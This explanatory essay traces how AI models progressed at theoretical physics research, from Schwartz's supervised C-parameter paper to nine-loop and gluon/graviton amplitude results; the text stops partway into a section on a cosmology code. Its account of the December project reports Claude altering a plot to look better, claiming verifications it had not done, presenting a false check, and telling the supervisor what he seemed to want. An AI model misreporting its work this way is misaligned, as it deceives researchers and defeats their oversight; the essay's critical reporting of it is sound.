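# How fast AI has improved at frontier research: from student-level physics projects to expert-level calculations

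## What counts as physics research by an AI, and how is its difficulty described?

Theoretical physicists use mathematics to work out what a theory of nature predicts. Around the end of 2025, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to carry out publishable calculations of this kind. Physicists have since tried to describe how well the models do this, mostly by comparing them with people at a particular career stage.

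In the last two weeks of December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed a calculation about the debris of particle collisions at the level of a second-year graduate student, while the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz checked and corrected its work throughout. On 25 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, had carried a calculation in particle theory one step further than specialists had, starting from a short prompt and with almost no scientific guidance. How much of the difference comes from a more capable model, and how much from a task better suited to AI?

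Schwartz described the December project in the essay *Vibe Physics* (2026), and Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, described the September calculation in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). Both essays appeared on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic paid von Hippel for his time, so it helps to compare their judgements with those of other physicists.

### What a research calculation involves

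A calculation starts with a question that a theory should answer but hasn't yet. Physicists can rarely calculate an exact answer, so they next decide what to leave out. Schwartz's example is quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. It gives a well-defined prediction for the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision, but nobody can calculate that prediction without approximating. Choosing an approximation is part of the physics, because the places where it breaks down can reveal a gap in the theory's foundations.

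Physicists then do the mathematics, which involves setting up integrals, expanding functions, and writing code for whatever is too long to do by hand. Checking the result takes as much skill, because often there is no known answer to compare it with. Instead, physicists check conditions that a correct result must satisfy. They change an arbitrary energy scale that enters the calculation but has no physical meaning, and see whether the answer stays the same. They also take a limit where an older, simpler calculation holds, and see whether the two agree. Finally, they interpret the result, for example by comparing it with collider data, where a clear mismatch may point to new physics.

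Schwartz thinks theoretical physics is harder for AI than mathematics because physics relies less on searching for formal proofs and more on intuition about approximations.

A model can do some of these steps while people do the rest. In an early 2026 result summarised by Anthropic (2026), physicists worked out the small cases by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and conjectured the general formula. Other systems aim to do "end-to-end" research, from hypothesis to finished paper, such as the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024. Schwartz finds the successes of such systems a bit forced, because they tend to run hundreds or thousands of trials and declare the best one interesting. It seems fair to count all of this as research, provided one says which steps the model did.

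### Amplitudes and loops

A scattering amplitude is a formula from which physicists compute how likely particles are to interact in a given way, such as two colliding gluons (the carriers of the strong force) producing four. The formula must respect the principles of the underlying theory. Krys mentions two in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*: the total momentum must be the same before and after the interaction, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one.

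Physicists usually cannot write the amplitude down in one go. They build it up as a series,

A = A₀ + g A₁ + g² A₂ + g³ A₃ + …

where g measures the strength of the force. The term A₁ is the one-loop correction, A₂ the two-loop correction, and so on. If g is 0.1, the three-loop term enters with a weight of one in a thousand, so each further loop refines the result by a smaller amount.

The name comes from Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to keep track of the terms. A closed loop in a drawing stands for short-lived intermediate particles whose momenta nobody observes, so physicists have to integrate over every value those momenta could take. According to *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024), this soon becomes intractable because the number of possible diagrams grows factorially with the number of loops. The factorial of 3 is 6, that of 8 is 40,320 and that of 9 is 362,880. These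 figures illustrate how fast the work grows, though they are not the actual diagram counts. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, according to the Science and Technology Daily reporter Zhang Mengran (张梦然, 2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*.

The September calculation reached nine loops in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills. Physicists use this simplified, highly symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force to develop calculation methods. In this theory, they can avoid summing diagrams by using the bootstrap method, in which they write down a general candidate for the amplitude and eliminate whatever violates known physical conditions. In *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, the China Science Daily reporter Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026) compares this to a sudoku, where the rules and a few given numbers can be enough to determine the whole grid.

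### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it can run code, read files and work through many steps towards a goal. The harness is the software that gives the model the tools, memory and instructions to do this.

Schwartz describes the move from web chatbots to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that gives the model access to files and a command line, as "the real phase transition". Models lose track of long projects when everything has to stay in a single conversation. In the December project, Claude wrote a summary file for each task and looked up earlier results when it needed them.

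Harnesses also differ in how much they leave to the model. Mishra-Sharma (2026) observed in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* that most scientists who used agents in March 2026 still managed each step in conversation. The alternative was to state the objective and let a team of agents work on it for days. Mishra-Sharma's method for doing this uses a test oracle (a trusted reference against which the agents can compare their output), notes that outlast a single session, and a scheme for dividing up the work. All three could improve the results of an unchanged model, which complicates any comparison of performance between two dates.

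### A ladder of research levels

Schwartz based his scale on how theory graduate students progress at Harvard. The three lowest levels in the table are his. The September calculation requires at least one more, and the top level describes what several physicists say is still missing.

| Rung | What the worker starts with | What the worker has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coursework (year one) | A set problem with a known solution | The solution |
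| Well-defined project (year two) | A question, an established method and a clear endpoint | A correct calculation, under close supervision |
| Open-ended project (year three onwards) | A topic | The direction, the approximations and sometimes a better question |
| Record-setting calculation | A well-known target and the methods behind the previous record | The skill, efficiency and computing power to go one step further |
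| New research direction | The state of the field | A question or principle that others take up |

Second-year projects are often follow-ups to earlier studies, with success more or less guaranteed. They let students learn the techniques and make mistakes that a supervisor can quickly spot. Schwartz deliberately picked such a project for Claude because he was confident he could do the calculation himself, and he reasoned that a model that failed with "training wheels" would certainly fail without them. He estimates that the models reached the coursework level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could handle basically any course Harvard offers, and the second-year level by December. These are an experienced supervisor's impressions, and the second is based largely on a single project.

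The fourth rung is specialist work. By Zhang's account, physicist Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and Stanford and various collaborators took from 2011 to 2023 to get from three loops to eight for the six-particle amplitude. Such records can depend on new discoveries as well as computing power. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, credit the eight-loop result partly to antipodal duality, which relates the six-gluon amplitude to a different quantity with only three points.

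The amplituhedron, which Nima Arkani-Hamed and Jaroslav Trnka introduced in 2013, is a good example of the top rung from Dixon's own field. It recasts planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills in terms of geometry, whereas the usual formulation starts from particles that interact at points in space. In the lecture slides *AI for Theory Data* (2026), Dixon asked whether AI could help find other such reformulations. The business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026) that, after the nine-loop result, Dixon said Claude had mainly used tools people had built over many years, and that the real breakthrough would be an AI that proposes new physical principles. He Song, who leads a Beijing group working on the same amplitudes, told Han that posing new questions and inventing methods matters far more than showing how hard a calculation AI can finish.

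Schwartz thinks the models lack "taste", the ability to tell in advance which research directions are worth pursuing. He thinks they produce plenty of ideas and do not lack creativity.

The rungs are not strictly ordered, though. A third-year student with an open-ended project has to make choices that a record-setting calculation may not require, because the field has already agreed on the calculation's target and published the method. By Schwartz's criteria of an established method and a clear endpoint, the nine-loop calculation looks like a very large second-year project, except that no supervisor already had the answer.

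### Four meanings of "level"

Part of the trouble is that "level" runs together four properties of a piece of work, and they can come apart.

One way to describe a problem's difficulty is by how hard its mathematics is. Von Hippel asked for something computationally hard because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it, while the amount of computation a problem needs seemed a more reliable measure. He set the challenge in a post on the blog 4gravitons, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, where he noted that amplitude researchers could in principle solve the field's big outstanding problems with known methods if they had much more computing power. He contrasted these problems with the "student-level results" that AI had produced until then.

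A calculation's difficulty is separate from the novelty of its method. A calculation can be long and easy to get wrong even when it follows a published procedure from start to finish.

The comparison with a student mostly conveys how much human guidance the AI needs. The blog post *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) sums up Schwartz's second-year student as one who never tires or complains but needs close checking and supervision. Guidance here means scientific input during the task: choosing steps, spotting errors, and saying what to check. Published papers and requests for progress reports do not count. However, a detailed enough paper can replace much of a supervisor's input, so low guidance is easier to achieve on a well-documented problem.

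Finally, results differ in importance, meaning what other people can do with them. A correct result isn't necessarily important. Schwartz later built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude used it to find connections between physics and fields such as ecology and population genetics. At first these connections were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable", according to the summary of Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*. He then worked with experts in those fields to apply the toolkit to questions they cared about.

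The nine-loop calculation shows how much the four can differ. It was difficult, and von Hippel had expected it to need either a lot of computing power or a new technique. But he wrote afterwards in *It Got to My Field* (2026), on 4gravitons, that it had "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". Novelty was therefore low, and Claude needed little guidance to follow the recipe. As for importance, he called the result a significant next step in an ongoing research programme, and thought it revealed little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. The December project was almost the reverse. The mathematics was within a student's reach and the supervision was heavy, but the paper contained a new factorization theorem, a rule for splitting a complicated prediction into simpler parts that physicists can calculate separately. That is more than most people would expect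 from a "second-year project". Schwartz says there aren't many such theorems, though he is judging his own paper.

### General capability and task suitability

General capability is skill that carries over to many tasks, including tasks that weren't chosen because they suit AI. Task suitability is how easy a task's own features make it for current AI. It helps if the method is known, if the answer is easy to check, and if the work consists entirely of text and code. Schwartz advises students to consider experimental science partly for this reason, since no amount of computing power would let Claude determine what is actually in a human cell.

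By October 2026, Schwartz called problems that suited the model "Claude-shaped" and had stopped struggling to make it work on the others. This is a sensible way to get science done, but it makes the record of successes harder to interpret, because a list of problems picked for their fit will look impressive even if the models remain weak elsewhere. Both cases here involved some selection. Schwartz chose a project with an established framework and a well-defined goal, and people at Anthropic chose the nine-loop amplitude from several open problems that von Hippel had named.

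A task's suitability for AI can't fully explain any success, because the model must still be able to do the task. The model, the task, the harness and the amount of supervision all changed between December 2025 and September 2026, so we can't tell from the two results alone how much each contributed.

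## How much human guidance did the student-level project of December 2025 need?

Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 over two weeks. Claude and two other language models did the algebra, wrote the code and drafted the text. Schwartz found a mistake in the formula the whole paper depended on, told Claude which checks to run, and caught it altering a plot to look better.

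### The Sudakov shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, the debris tends to come out in a few narrow sprays, called jets. The C-parameter describes the overall shape of the debris with a single number:

C = (3/2) × Σ |pᵢ| |pⱼ| sin²θᵢⱼ / (Σ |pₖ|)²

Here p is a particle's momentum, θ is the angle between two particles, and the upper sum runs over all pairs. C is 0 when two particles fly off back to back and 1 when the debris spreads evenly in all directions.

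Three massless particles can reach at most C = 3/4, when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. Anything higher needs a fourth particle. The simplest approximation allows for only three, so its predicted distribution drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation includes a fourth, but its prediction rises to infinity just above 3/4. Catani and Webber described this problem in 1997 and called such a point a Sudakov shoulder, according to *Detailed Review of Original C-Parameter Literature*, a summary that Claude wrote for the project and Anthropic published.

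The infinity comes from logarithms. Let c = (8/3)(C − 3/4) be the rescaled distance above the shoulder. Relative to the height of the step, the largest term in the second approximation is

x = (α/2π)(2C_F + C_A) ln²c ≈ 0.11 ln²c,

where α ≈ 0.118 is the strength of the strong force, and C_F = 4/3 and C_A = 3 describe how readily quarks and gluons radiate. At c = 0.01, x is about 2.3, so the "correction" is more than twice as large as the thing it corrects. Later approximations bring in higher powers of x, so stopping after any fixed number of them doesn't help. Resummation means adding up the whole infinite series of such terms:

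x − x²/2 + x³/6 − … = 1 − e⁻ˣ

At c = 0.01 the sum is about 0.9, and it approaches 1 as c goes to zero. The curve now joins the top of the step smoothly.

This simple sum keeps only the largest logarithms. Schwartz also wanted the next-largest ones, an accuracy called next-to-leading logarithmic, or NLL. For that he needed a factorization theorem, which splits the prediction into parts. The hard function describes the production of the three energetic particles, three jet functions describe the spray that each one turns into, and the soft function describes the low-energy radiation between them. Each part has its own natural energy scale, and the large logarithms come from the ratios of these scales. Physicists calculate each part at its own scale, then add up the logarithms by using equations for how the parts change with scale to bring them all to a common one.

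*Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass* (Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang, 2022) had already done this for two other measures of the debris's shape, and the December project extended its method to a third. Schwartz was confident that he could solve the problem himself, and he liked its connection to the foundations of quantum field theory. The physics was understood in principle but still lacked a careful and complete treatment.

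### From one prompt to 102 tasks

Schwartz wanted to know whether any set of written instructions, like those he might give a talented second-year student, could get a model to produce a good physics paper. He therefore allowed himself only text prompts to Claude Code, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if he had used only text prompts with them too.

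Schwartz first tried asking for the whole paper in one prompt. He specified the quantity and the accuracy, and asked for a derivation of the factorization formula, a comparison with earlier results, checks against a simulation program called EVENT2, and a final plot with uncertainty bands. All the frontier models "failed pitifully". He doesn't say how they failed, so it's hard to know how close any of them came. The prompt already contained some scientific guidance, since he named the simulation to compare with.

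Next, he had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each write a plan, and asked them to merge the best ideas. Claude divided the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages, from kinematics to documentation, and worked through the stages in about two and a half hours, writing up each task in its own file. The first file, which Anthropic published as *Detailed Review of the Thrust/HJM Shoulder Paper*, lists the insights from the 2022 paper that seemed relevant to the C-parameter, including its factorization formula. Copying from that paper later caused the project's most serious error.

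Claude needed supervision even at this stage. It declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks, and later tried to merge two tasks into one. When it crashed and lost its context, Schwartz restarted it and told it to do one task at a time and wait for him to look at the summary.

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. It had also compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program, and produced plots in which theory and simulation seemed to agree. By 22 December the draft looked professional to Schwartz, but he changed his mind when he read it closely. Getting the results right took about another week.

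The figures at the end of *Vibe Physics* give an idea of the scale:

| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Claude sessions | 270 |
| Messages exchanged | 51,248 |
| Text read by the model | about 27.5 million tokens |
| Text written by the model | about 8.6 million tokens |
| Draft versions | 110 |
| Computing time for simulations | about 40 hours |
| Human oversight | about 50–60 hours |

A token is a word or part of a word. The message count overstates the supervision. Schwartz can't have typed more than a small share of the 51,248 messages, because that many in 60 hours would be one every four seconds. Most were presumably Claude's own steps as it ran programs and read files. The hours are a better measure of how much help Claude needed, though they don't show what kind of help it was.

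### The wrong formula at the base of the paper

The most serious error was in the factorization formula. In Schwartz (2025), *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder*, a draft dated 22 December, Claude only rescaled the jet functions from the 2022 paper, but the C-parameter needs new ones.

The reason is geometric. If all the particles lie in one plane, C can't exceed 3/4, so only momentum out of the plane can push an event over the shoulder. When a jet splits in two, what matters is the direction in which it splits as well as its mass. In the draft, a jet of mass m raised C by

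(8/3) m²/Q²,

whichever way it split, where Q is the total energy. Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, the finished paper, has

(9/2) sin²φ × m²/Q²,

where φ is the angle between the splitting and the plane of the event. A jet that splits within the plane now contributes nothing. Claude had already applied this rule to the soft radiation in the draft, and even listed it as a key property. It just hadn't applied the same rule to the jets.

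Schwartz also missed the problem at first and took hours to confirm it, perhaps partly because the most obvious tests couldn't reveal it. The correct jet and soft functions both contain extra terms proportional to ln 3, which cancel in the first logarithms above the shoulder. The wrong draft and the finished paper therefore give the same coefficients for those logarithms, which agree with Catani and Webber's 1997 result. The error matters only in the full resummation, where the jet and soft functions evolve from different scales.

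Once Schwartz had diagnosed the error, he needed only one short prompt to get it fixed. He told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude then corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it. Most of the work behind the prompt was the diagnosis, so the prompt's length understates Schwartz's contribution.

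### Results that looked right

Other errors were harder to excuse as honest mistakes. Physicists estimate the uncertainty of a prediction like this one by varying the scales at which they evaluate the hard, jet and soft functions. An exact answer wouldn't depend on these scales, so how far the curve moves roughly measures what the approximation leaves out. Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band that included all three variations. Claude dropped the hard variation as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The resulting plot looked excellent, but Schwartz now realised he would have to check every step himself.

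Claude also claimed to have verified things it hadn't. When Schwartz asked it to show that its formulas agreed with the ordinary step-by-step approximation, it produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. When he questioned a term with ln 3, Claude admitted it had been "masking the problem".

Schwartz's December draft contains a false check. Claude claimed to have found, by "direct calculation", the number that controls how the soft function changes with scale. Its answer, 12C_F + 2β₀, was what the draft's consistency condition required, and Claude presented the agreement as a nontrivial check. But β₀ depends on the number of quark types, which contradicts the draft's statement elsewhere that the soft function at this order is proportional to 2C_F + C_A. The finished paper has 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3 instead. A reader could have spotted the contradiction without knowing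 the right answer, by comparing two sections of the draft.

Claude also didn't know which tests to run. Schwartz had to walk it through the standard ones, such as changing the arbitrary energy scale and taking known limits. Each test exposed bugs. He estimates a student unfamiliar with these tests might need two weeks for each, whereas Claude understood a brief instruction and finished in about five minutes.

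### What Claude could fix and what it could find

The errors in Schwartz's account differ mainly in how much help Claude needed to get past them.

| Help needed | What it solved |
| --- | --- |
| More attempts | Wrong factors of 2 and badly chosen histogram bins in the simulation plots |
| A general order to check again | Results missing from the draft, and formulas that didn't match Claude's own notes |
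| Another model | The hardest integral, which GPT solved |
| The name of a standard test | Bugs in the equations and code |
| A diagnosis by Schwartz | The wrong jet functions, and a derivation that started from a formula for only three particles |
| Schwartz's own close reading | Terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed |

Claude was much better at fixing errors than at finding them. It could derive a new jet function, but it didn't recognize that it needed one because it had wrongly concluded that the old one was correct.

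Schwartz found ways to get more out of the models before stepping in himself. He had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. Agreement between all three was a good sign but not proof, since none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, so a stray log(4π) survived. He also asked Claude to check again until it found nothing new, because it tended to stop after finding one error. He wrote standing instructions that banned phrases such as "this becomes" where Claude might use them to skip a step, but the instructions helped only a little.

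Repeated checking can also backfire. While preparing for a Danish exam, von Hippel noted on 4gravitons that rereading your own work misses some mistakes however often you do it, and can lead you to "correct" things that were right. Schwartz saw something similar with Claude. When he pressed it hard on a question, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer. A supervisor who didn't already have a good idea of the answer would have found this hard to notice.

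Claude seems to have calculated at the level of a student but judged its own work less well than a good student would. Schwartz says he would also have had to check everything in a student's first project, but that a student would never have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

### The finished paper

The paper came out on 5 January 2026. The resummed curve is smooth across the shoulder, with an uncertainty of about 15 to 20 percent. The paper also corrects a misprint in a formula published by earlier researchers. Schwartz wrote in March that other physicists were using the paper and that a follow-up comparison with experimental data was under way.

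Some slips remained even after 110 drafts. The conclusions of Schwartz's finished paper state that every ingredient for the next level of accuracy has been assembled, but an earlier section lists two that still require new calculations. Also, when the paper expands its resummed formula to first order, the ln²c term is twice as large as it should be to give the prediction that follows. That prediction agrees with the simulation, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up and needn't affect the final plot. Schwartz had complained about this kind of mistake from the start.

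The December draft listed Claude as a co-author, but Schwartz removed Claude because the preprint server doesn't accept language models as authors, on the grounds that they can't take responsibility. According to the finished paper, Claude "performed all calculations", while Schwartz directed the project, validated the results and takes full responsibility. This slightly overstates Claude's role, because GPT solved the hardest integral. In the acknowledgements, Schwartz mentions GPT and Gemini, and thanks Bhattacharya and Zhang, his co-authors on the 2022 paper, for helpful discussions. So he wasn't the only human expert involved, although the paper doesn't describe those discussions.

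Other physicists doubted how far the result would carry over to other problems. Douglas Natelson, in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, pointed out that the tools work best in well-explored areas, and that a colleague had found them much less effective on little-studied problems in higher dimensions. An anonymous reader of the post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. In his essay, Schwartz presents the project as one he chose in advance and doesn't mention discarded alternatives, but he says that he failed at most of the more ambitious problems he tried afterwards.

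### Saving a supervisor's time, and training a student

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. He concludes that Claude sped up his research tenfold. These figures are an expert's guesses, because nobody did the same project without Claude for comparison.

The speed-up also depends on whose time we count. If a supervisor meets a student for an hour a week, a project of one to two years takes 50 to 100 hours of the supervisor's time. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on Claude, roughly what a student might have needed. On that assumption, Claude mainly made the project finish sooner. It saved much more of Schwartz's own time if the alternative was to do everything himself.

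But a student learns from those hours. Minas Karamanis argued, in an essay quoted in danq.me's *the machines are fine im worried about us* (2026), that people learn by getting things wrong and working out where their reasoning broke. On this view, nodding along to Claude's output is like reading the solutions to a problem set, which makes students feel they understand the material until they take the exam. Von Hippel likewise wrote in *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026) that the main point of a student project is to train the student, so an AI that needs the same supervision isn't very useful.

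One reply is that not all drudgery is educational. Euler calculated digits of transcendental numbers by hand, and students who leave this to a computer seem to do fine. Von Hippel answers that programming still teaches people to be precise and to follow the consequences of small details. Checking an AI's output requires the same skills, but prompting is a poor way to learn them because its effects are unpredictable. Schwartz, who was relieved to hand over the fits and statistical analysis, acknowledges that such grunt work is one of the main ways graduate students learn.

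This objection is about the purpose of student projects, so it doesn't count against Claude's ability to do one, but it does identify a weakness in the comparison. A student who has had to derive a new jet function will probably remember to ask about it next time. Claude kept going back to textbook conventions within a single project, even after writing down the ones it was supposed to use. Von Hippel also notes that, by default, a language model starts each session without what it learned in the last. Notes can help, but he hasn't seen any that come close to what a scientist remembers from a career.

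### Schwartz's forecast

Schwartz judged that AI reached the first-year level in August 2025 and the second-year level in December. By what he called "blunt extrapolation", he predicted that it would reach the PhD or postdoc level by around March 2027. That roughly fits his dates, since one level every four months would add almost four levels in the 15 months after December. But the extrapolation relies on two impressionistic points and assumes that each step up is equally hard.

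The nine-loop calculation came six months before the date Schwartz had forecast. It required little scientific guidance, and von Hippel doubted on 4gravitons that Anthropic could have done it six months earlier. So Schwartz's forecast looks, if anything, too cautious for difficult calculations that use a known method. But he expects more from advanced students, who have to choose their own direction, while specialists had already agreed on the nine-loop target.

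*Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Schwartz made a bolder prediction at a physics conference in Denver in March 2026, that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. His evidence was that the number of adjustable values in a model, which he used as a measure of its intelligence, was growing roughly tenfold each year. That number is a poor measure of research ability, because nobody could have predicted from it that Claude would be able to derive a jet function but not notice that it needed one.

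The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, giving his personal view, objected that the essence of good physics is asking questions, which so far only people do. He and Schwartz both thought that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. That forecast is much looser than March 2027, and it concerns an ability that Schwartz expects students to start developing in their third year.

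## What did AI do in physics calculations between February and August 2026?

By March 2026, AI systems had already worked on physics problems for hours or days with little human help, so the independence that Claude showed in September did not appear overnight. Their tasks were narrower, though, and in May a physicist reported that Claude had failed at a calculation that ordinary software can do. Four cases show the range:

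| Task | Date | Model | People's part | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A formula for gluons | 12 February | GPT-5.2 Pro, then an internal OpenAI system | Found the problem and worked out the small cases | A step-by-step calculation by hand, and known identities |
| The same for gravitons | 4 March | GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model | Supplied the gluon paper and short prompts, then checked the result | Two separate derivations |
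| A cosmology code | 23 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Set the goal, agreed a plan and looked in occasionally | Comparison with an established code |
| Feynman diagrams in a three-dimensional theory | 20 May | Claude, version not stated | Tried to get Claude to do the calculation | Not stated |

### A short formula for gluons

A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its direction of motion. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found a famously short formula for the amplitude when two gluons are minus and the rest are plus. The formula applies at tree level, the first term of the series, which has no loops. With only one minus gluon, the textbook amplitude is zero. Krys, who wrote a PhD thesis on such amplitudes, had used that result for years without questioning it.

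The textbook argument that the amplitude is zero relies on counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector that must be paired with another polarization vector or with a momentum. A convenient choice of reference vectors makes every pairing between polarization vectors zero, so all n need a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2. The argument fails when the momenta are half-collinear, a special alignment in which this choice requires dividing by zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amplitude can be nonzero in this case. The alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so the result makes no direct prediction for a collider.

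The physicists found this loophole themselves. They then derived a recursion, a rule for building the amplitude for many gluons out of smaller pieces, and worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. In the half-collinear regime, what remains of each gluon's momentum is an arrow in a plane. Let s(i, j) be +1 or −1 depending on which side of arrow i arrow j points. Apart from standard factors, the amplitude for four gluons is

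A₄ = ½ [s(2,3) s(4,1) + s(1,2) s(3,4)].

For six gluons there are already 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the special case in which one incoming gluon decays into all the others. They turn into products, such as

A₄ = ¼ [s(1,2) + s(2,3)] [s(3,4) + s(4,1)].

From four such examples, the model conjectured a formula for any number of gluons:

Aₙ = product over m = 2, …, n − 1 of ½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2+…+m)],

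where the last symbol compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to m. Every factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the whole amplitude is too. Six gluons now take four factors.

An internal OpenAI system then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The recursion adds up all the ways of dividing the outgoing gluons into groups. In the decay case, any division with a group of two or more contributes nothing. This leaves only the division with every gluon on its own, and rewriting that term gives the formula.

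The physicists checked by hand that the formula satisfies the recursion, which is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams. They also checked that it obeys the soft theorem, which determines how it behaves as one gluon's energy goes to zero, and several identities that relate different orderings of the gluons. The checks and the write-up took a week. Schwartz had spent about as long looking for errors in Claude's December draft, but a wrong guess at this formula would almost certainly have failed the recursion.

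### How hard was the AI's part?

Von Hippel (2026), in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like*, compared the 12-hour run to what an unusually bright student might contribute over several months. He thought the general formula was easy to guess once the examples were in the right form. Getting them into that form takes some skill with computer algebra, but he expected most students to manage it after perhaps a couple of weeks of trial and error.

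Von Hippel was more interested in the proof, which starts from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned method that none of the human authors are known for using regularly. A student who used it would be showing initiative, because they would have had to learn it from someone other than their supervisor. Von Hippel was less impressed when a language model did it, since its training wasn't limited to one supervisor's papers, but he thought suggesting ideas from neighbouring areas could be quite useful.

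Krys rated the same proof much higher, estimating that someone with Krys's own training would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding it without strong assistance. Both people had worked on amplitudes, so their disagreement is a reason to be careful with labels like "student-level".

Neither of them could see how the AI did it, because the prompts and outputs were never published. Von Hippel couldn't tell whether someone had told the system to look for a special case, whether it succeeded on the first try, or what the run cost. He didn't think the physicists were hiding anything, since theory papers normally leave out who did what, but he called this practice "entirely inappropriate" for a paper that showcases a new technology. The identity of the second system is also unclear. Guevara and colleagues call it a new internal model, whereas OpenAI describes a "scaffolded" version of GPT-5.2,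 meaning the same model in a more elaborate harness. We therefore can't say whether a better model or a better harness produced the proof.

Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, said the team had tried the same problem on ChatGPT in spring 2025 and it "just fumbled", according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). AI succeeded less than a year later, and the problem was no easier. This comparison with an earlier model is better evidence of improvement than most of what we have from these months, but the conditions also changed. In 2026 the team had access to OpenAI's internal system and help from Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had joined the company.

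Strominger had also picked a problem that had resisted a lot of effort but was clear enough to explain to an AI. In OpenAI's announcement, Nima Arkani-Hamed said he had long felt that computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and he called this example especially well suited to modern AI tools. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) also considered it well suited to AI, but rated the result a step beyond Schwartz's project because the model had contributed something that the humans had looked for and not found.

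People came up with the idea of questioning the textbook. Krys tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could have come up with it, with web search turned off. Krys asked whether the standard argument has exceptions, and in three or four attempts Claude gave no sign of considering special momenta. Claude found the loophole when Krys told it that the argument fails for a particular arrangement of momenta and asked which one, and in what kind of spacetime.

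Some specialists did not find the loophole itself very surprising. Vasily Sotnikov commented under von Hippel's post that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero for essentially the same reason, although he considered the general formula new. Von Hippel replied that probably few people had thought it through. By August, other theorists were citing the result as an exception to the rule. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the usual zero and then notes the half-collinear case.

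### From gluons to gravitons

The same team soon extended the formula to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. This time they released their first conversation with GPT-5.2 Pro, dated 17 February, five days after the gluon paper came out. They gave the model that paper and asked it to "generalize this paper to the gravity case", with two warnings about where the theories differ.

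Krys had expected to see physicists correcting mistakes and explaining concepts, but found prompts such as "go ahead" and "yes please do that", and concluded that there was basically no strong steering. That seems to slightly understate the physicists' role. One prompt told the model to use the matrix tree theorem, a result about counting networks. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) later praised this as the model's "beautiful and surprising technique". Another prompt asked for a special case where the formula gets simpler, and suggested putting the momenta in a particular order. The special case in the finished paper has such an ordering. The model may well have suggested the theorem first, since many of the prompts accept its proposals, but the physicists still chose some of the steps.

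The simplification was again large. For five gravitons, the general expression has 44 terms. In the special case it shrinks to

([21] + [31] + [41]) ([32] + [42]) [43],

where [ij] is the signed area spanned by arrows i and j. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, derived the general version of this formula in two ways. One uses a symmetry of gravity, together with an assumption about how smoothly the amplitude varies. The other uses a recursion equivalent to summing diagrams and doesn't need that assumption.

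The paper came out on 4 March, 15 days after the conversation. OpenAI says checking and writing took much of that time. Krys thought the ideas and proofs alone would have taken people weeks or months, but the model had a complete worked example to follow. As with the December project, much of the method came from an earlier paper by the same physicists. GPT-5.2 Pro seems to have adapted it with far less correction than Claude needed for the C-parameter, at least in the conversation OpenAI released.

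### A cosmology code

The longest run in these months involved writing a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It solves linked equations to track photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe. Cosmologists compare its predictions with telescope data to work out, for example, how much dark matter there is.

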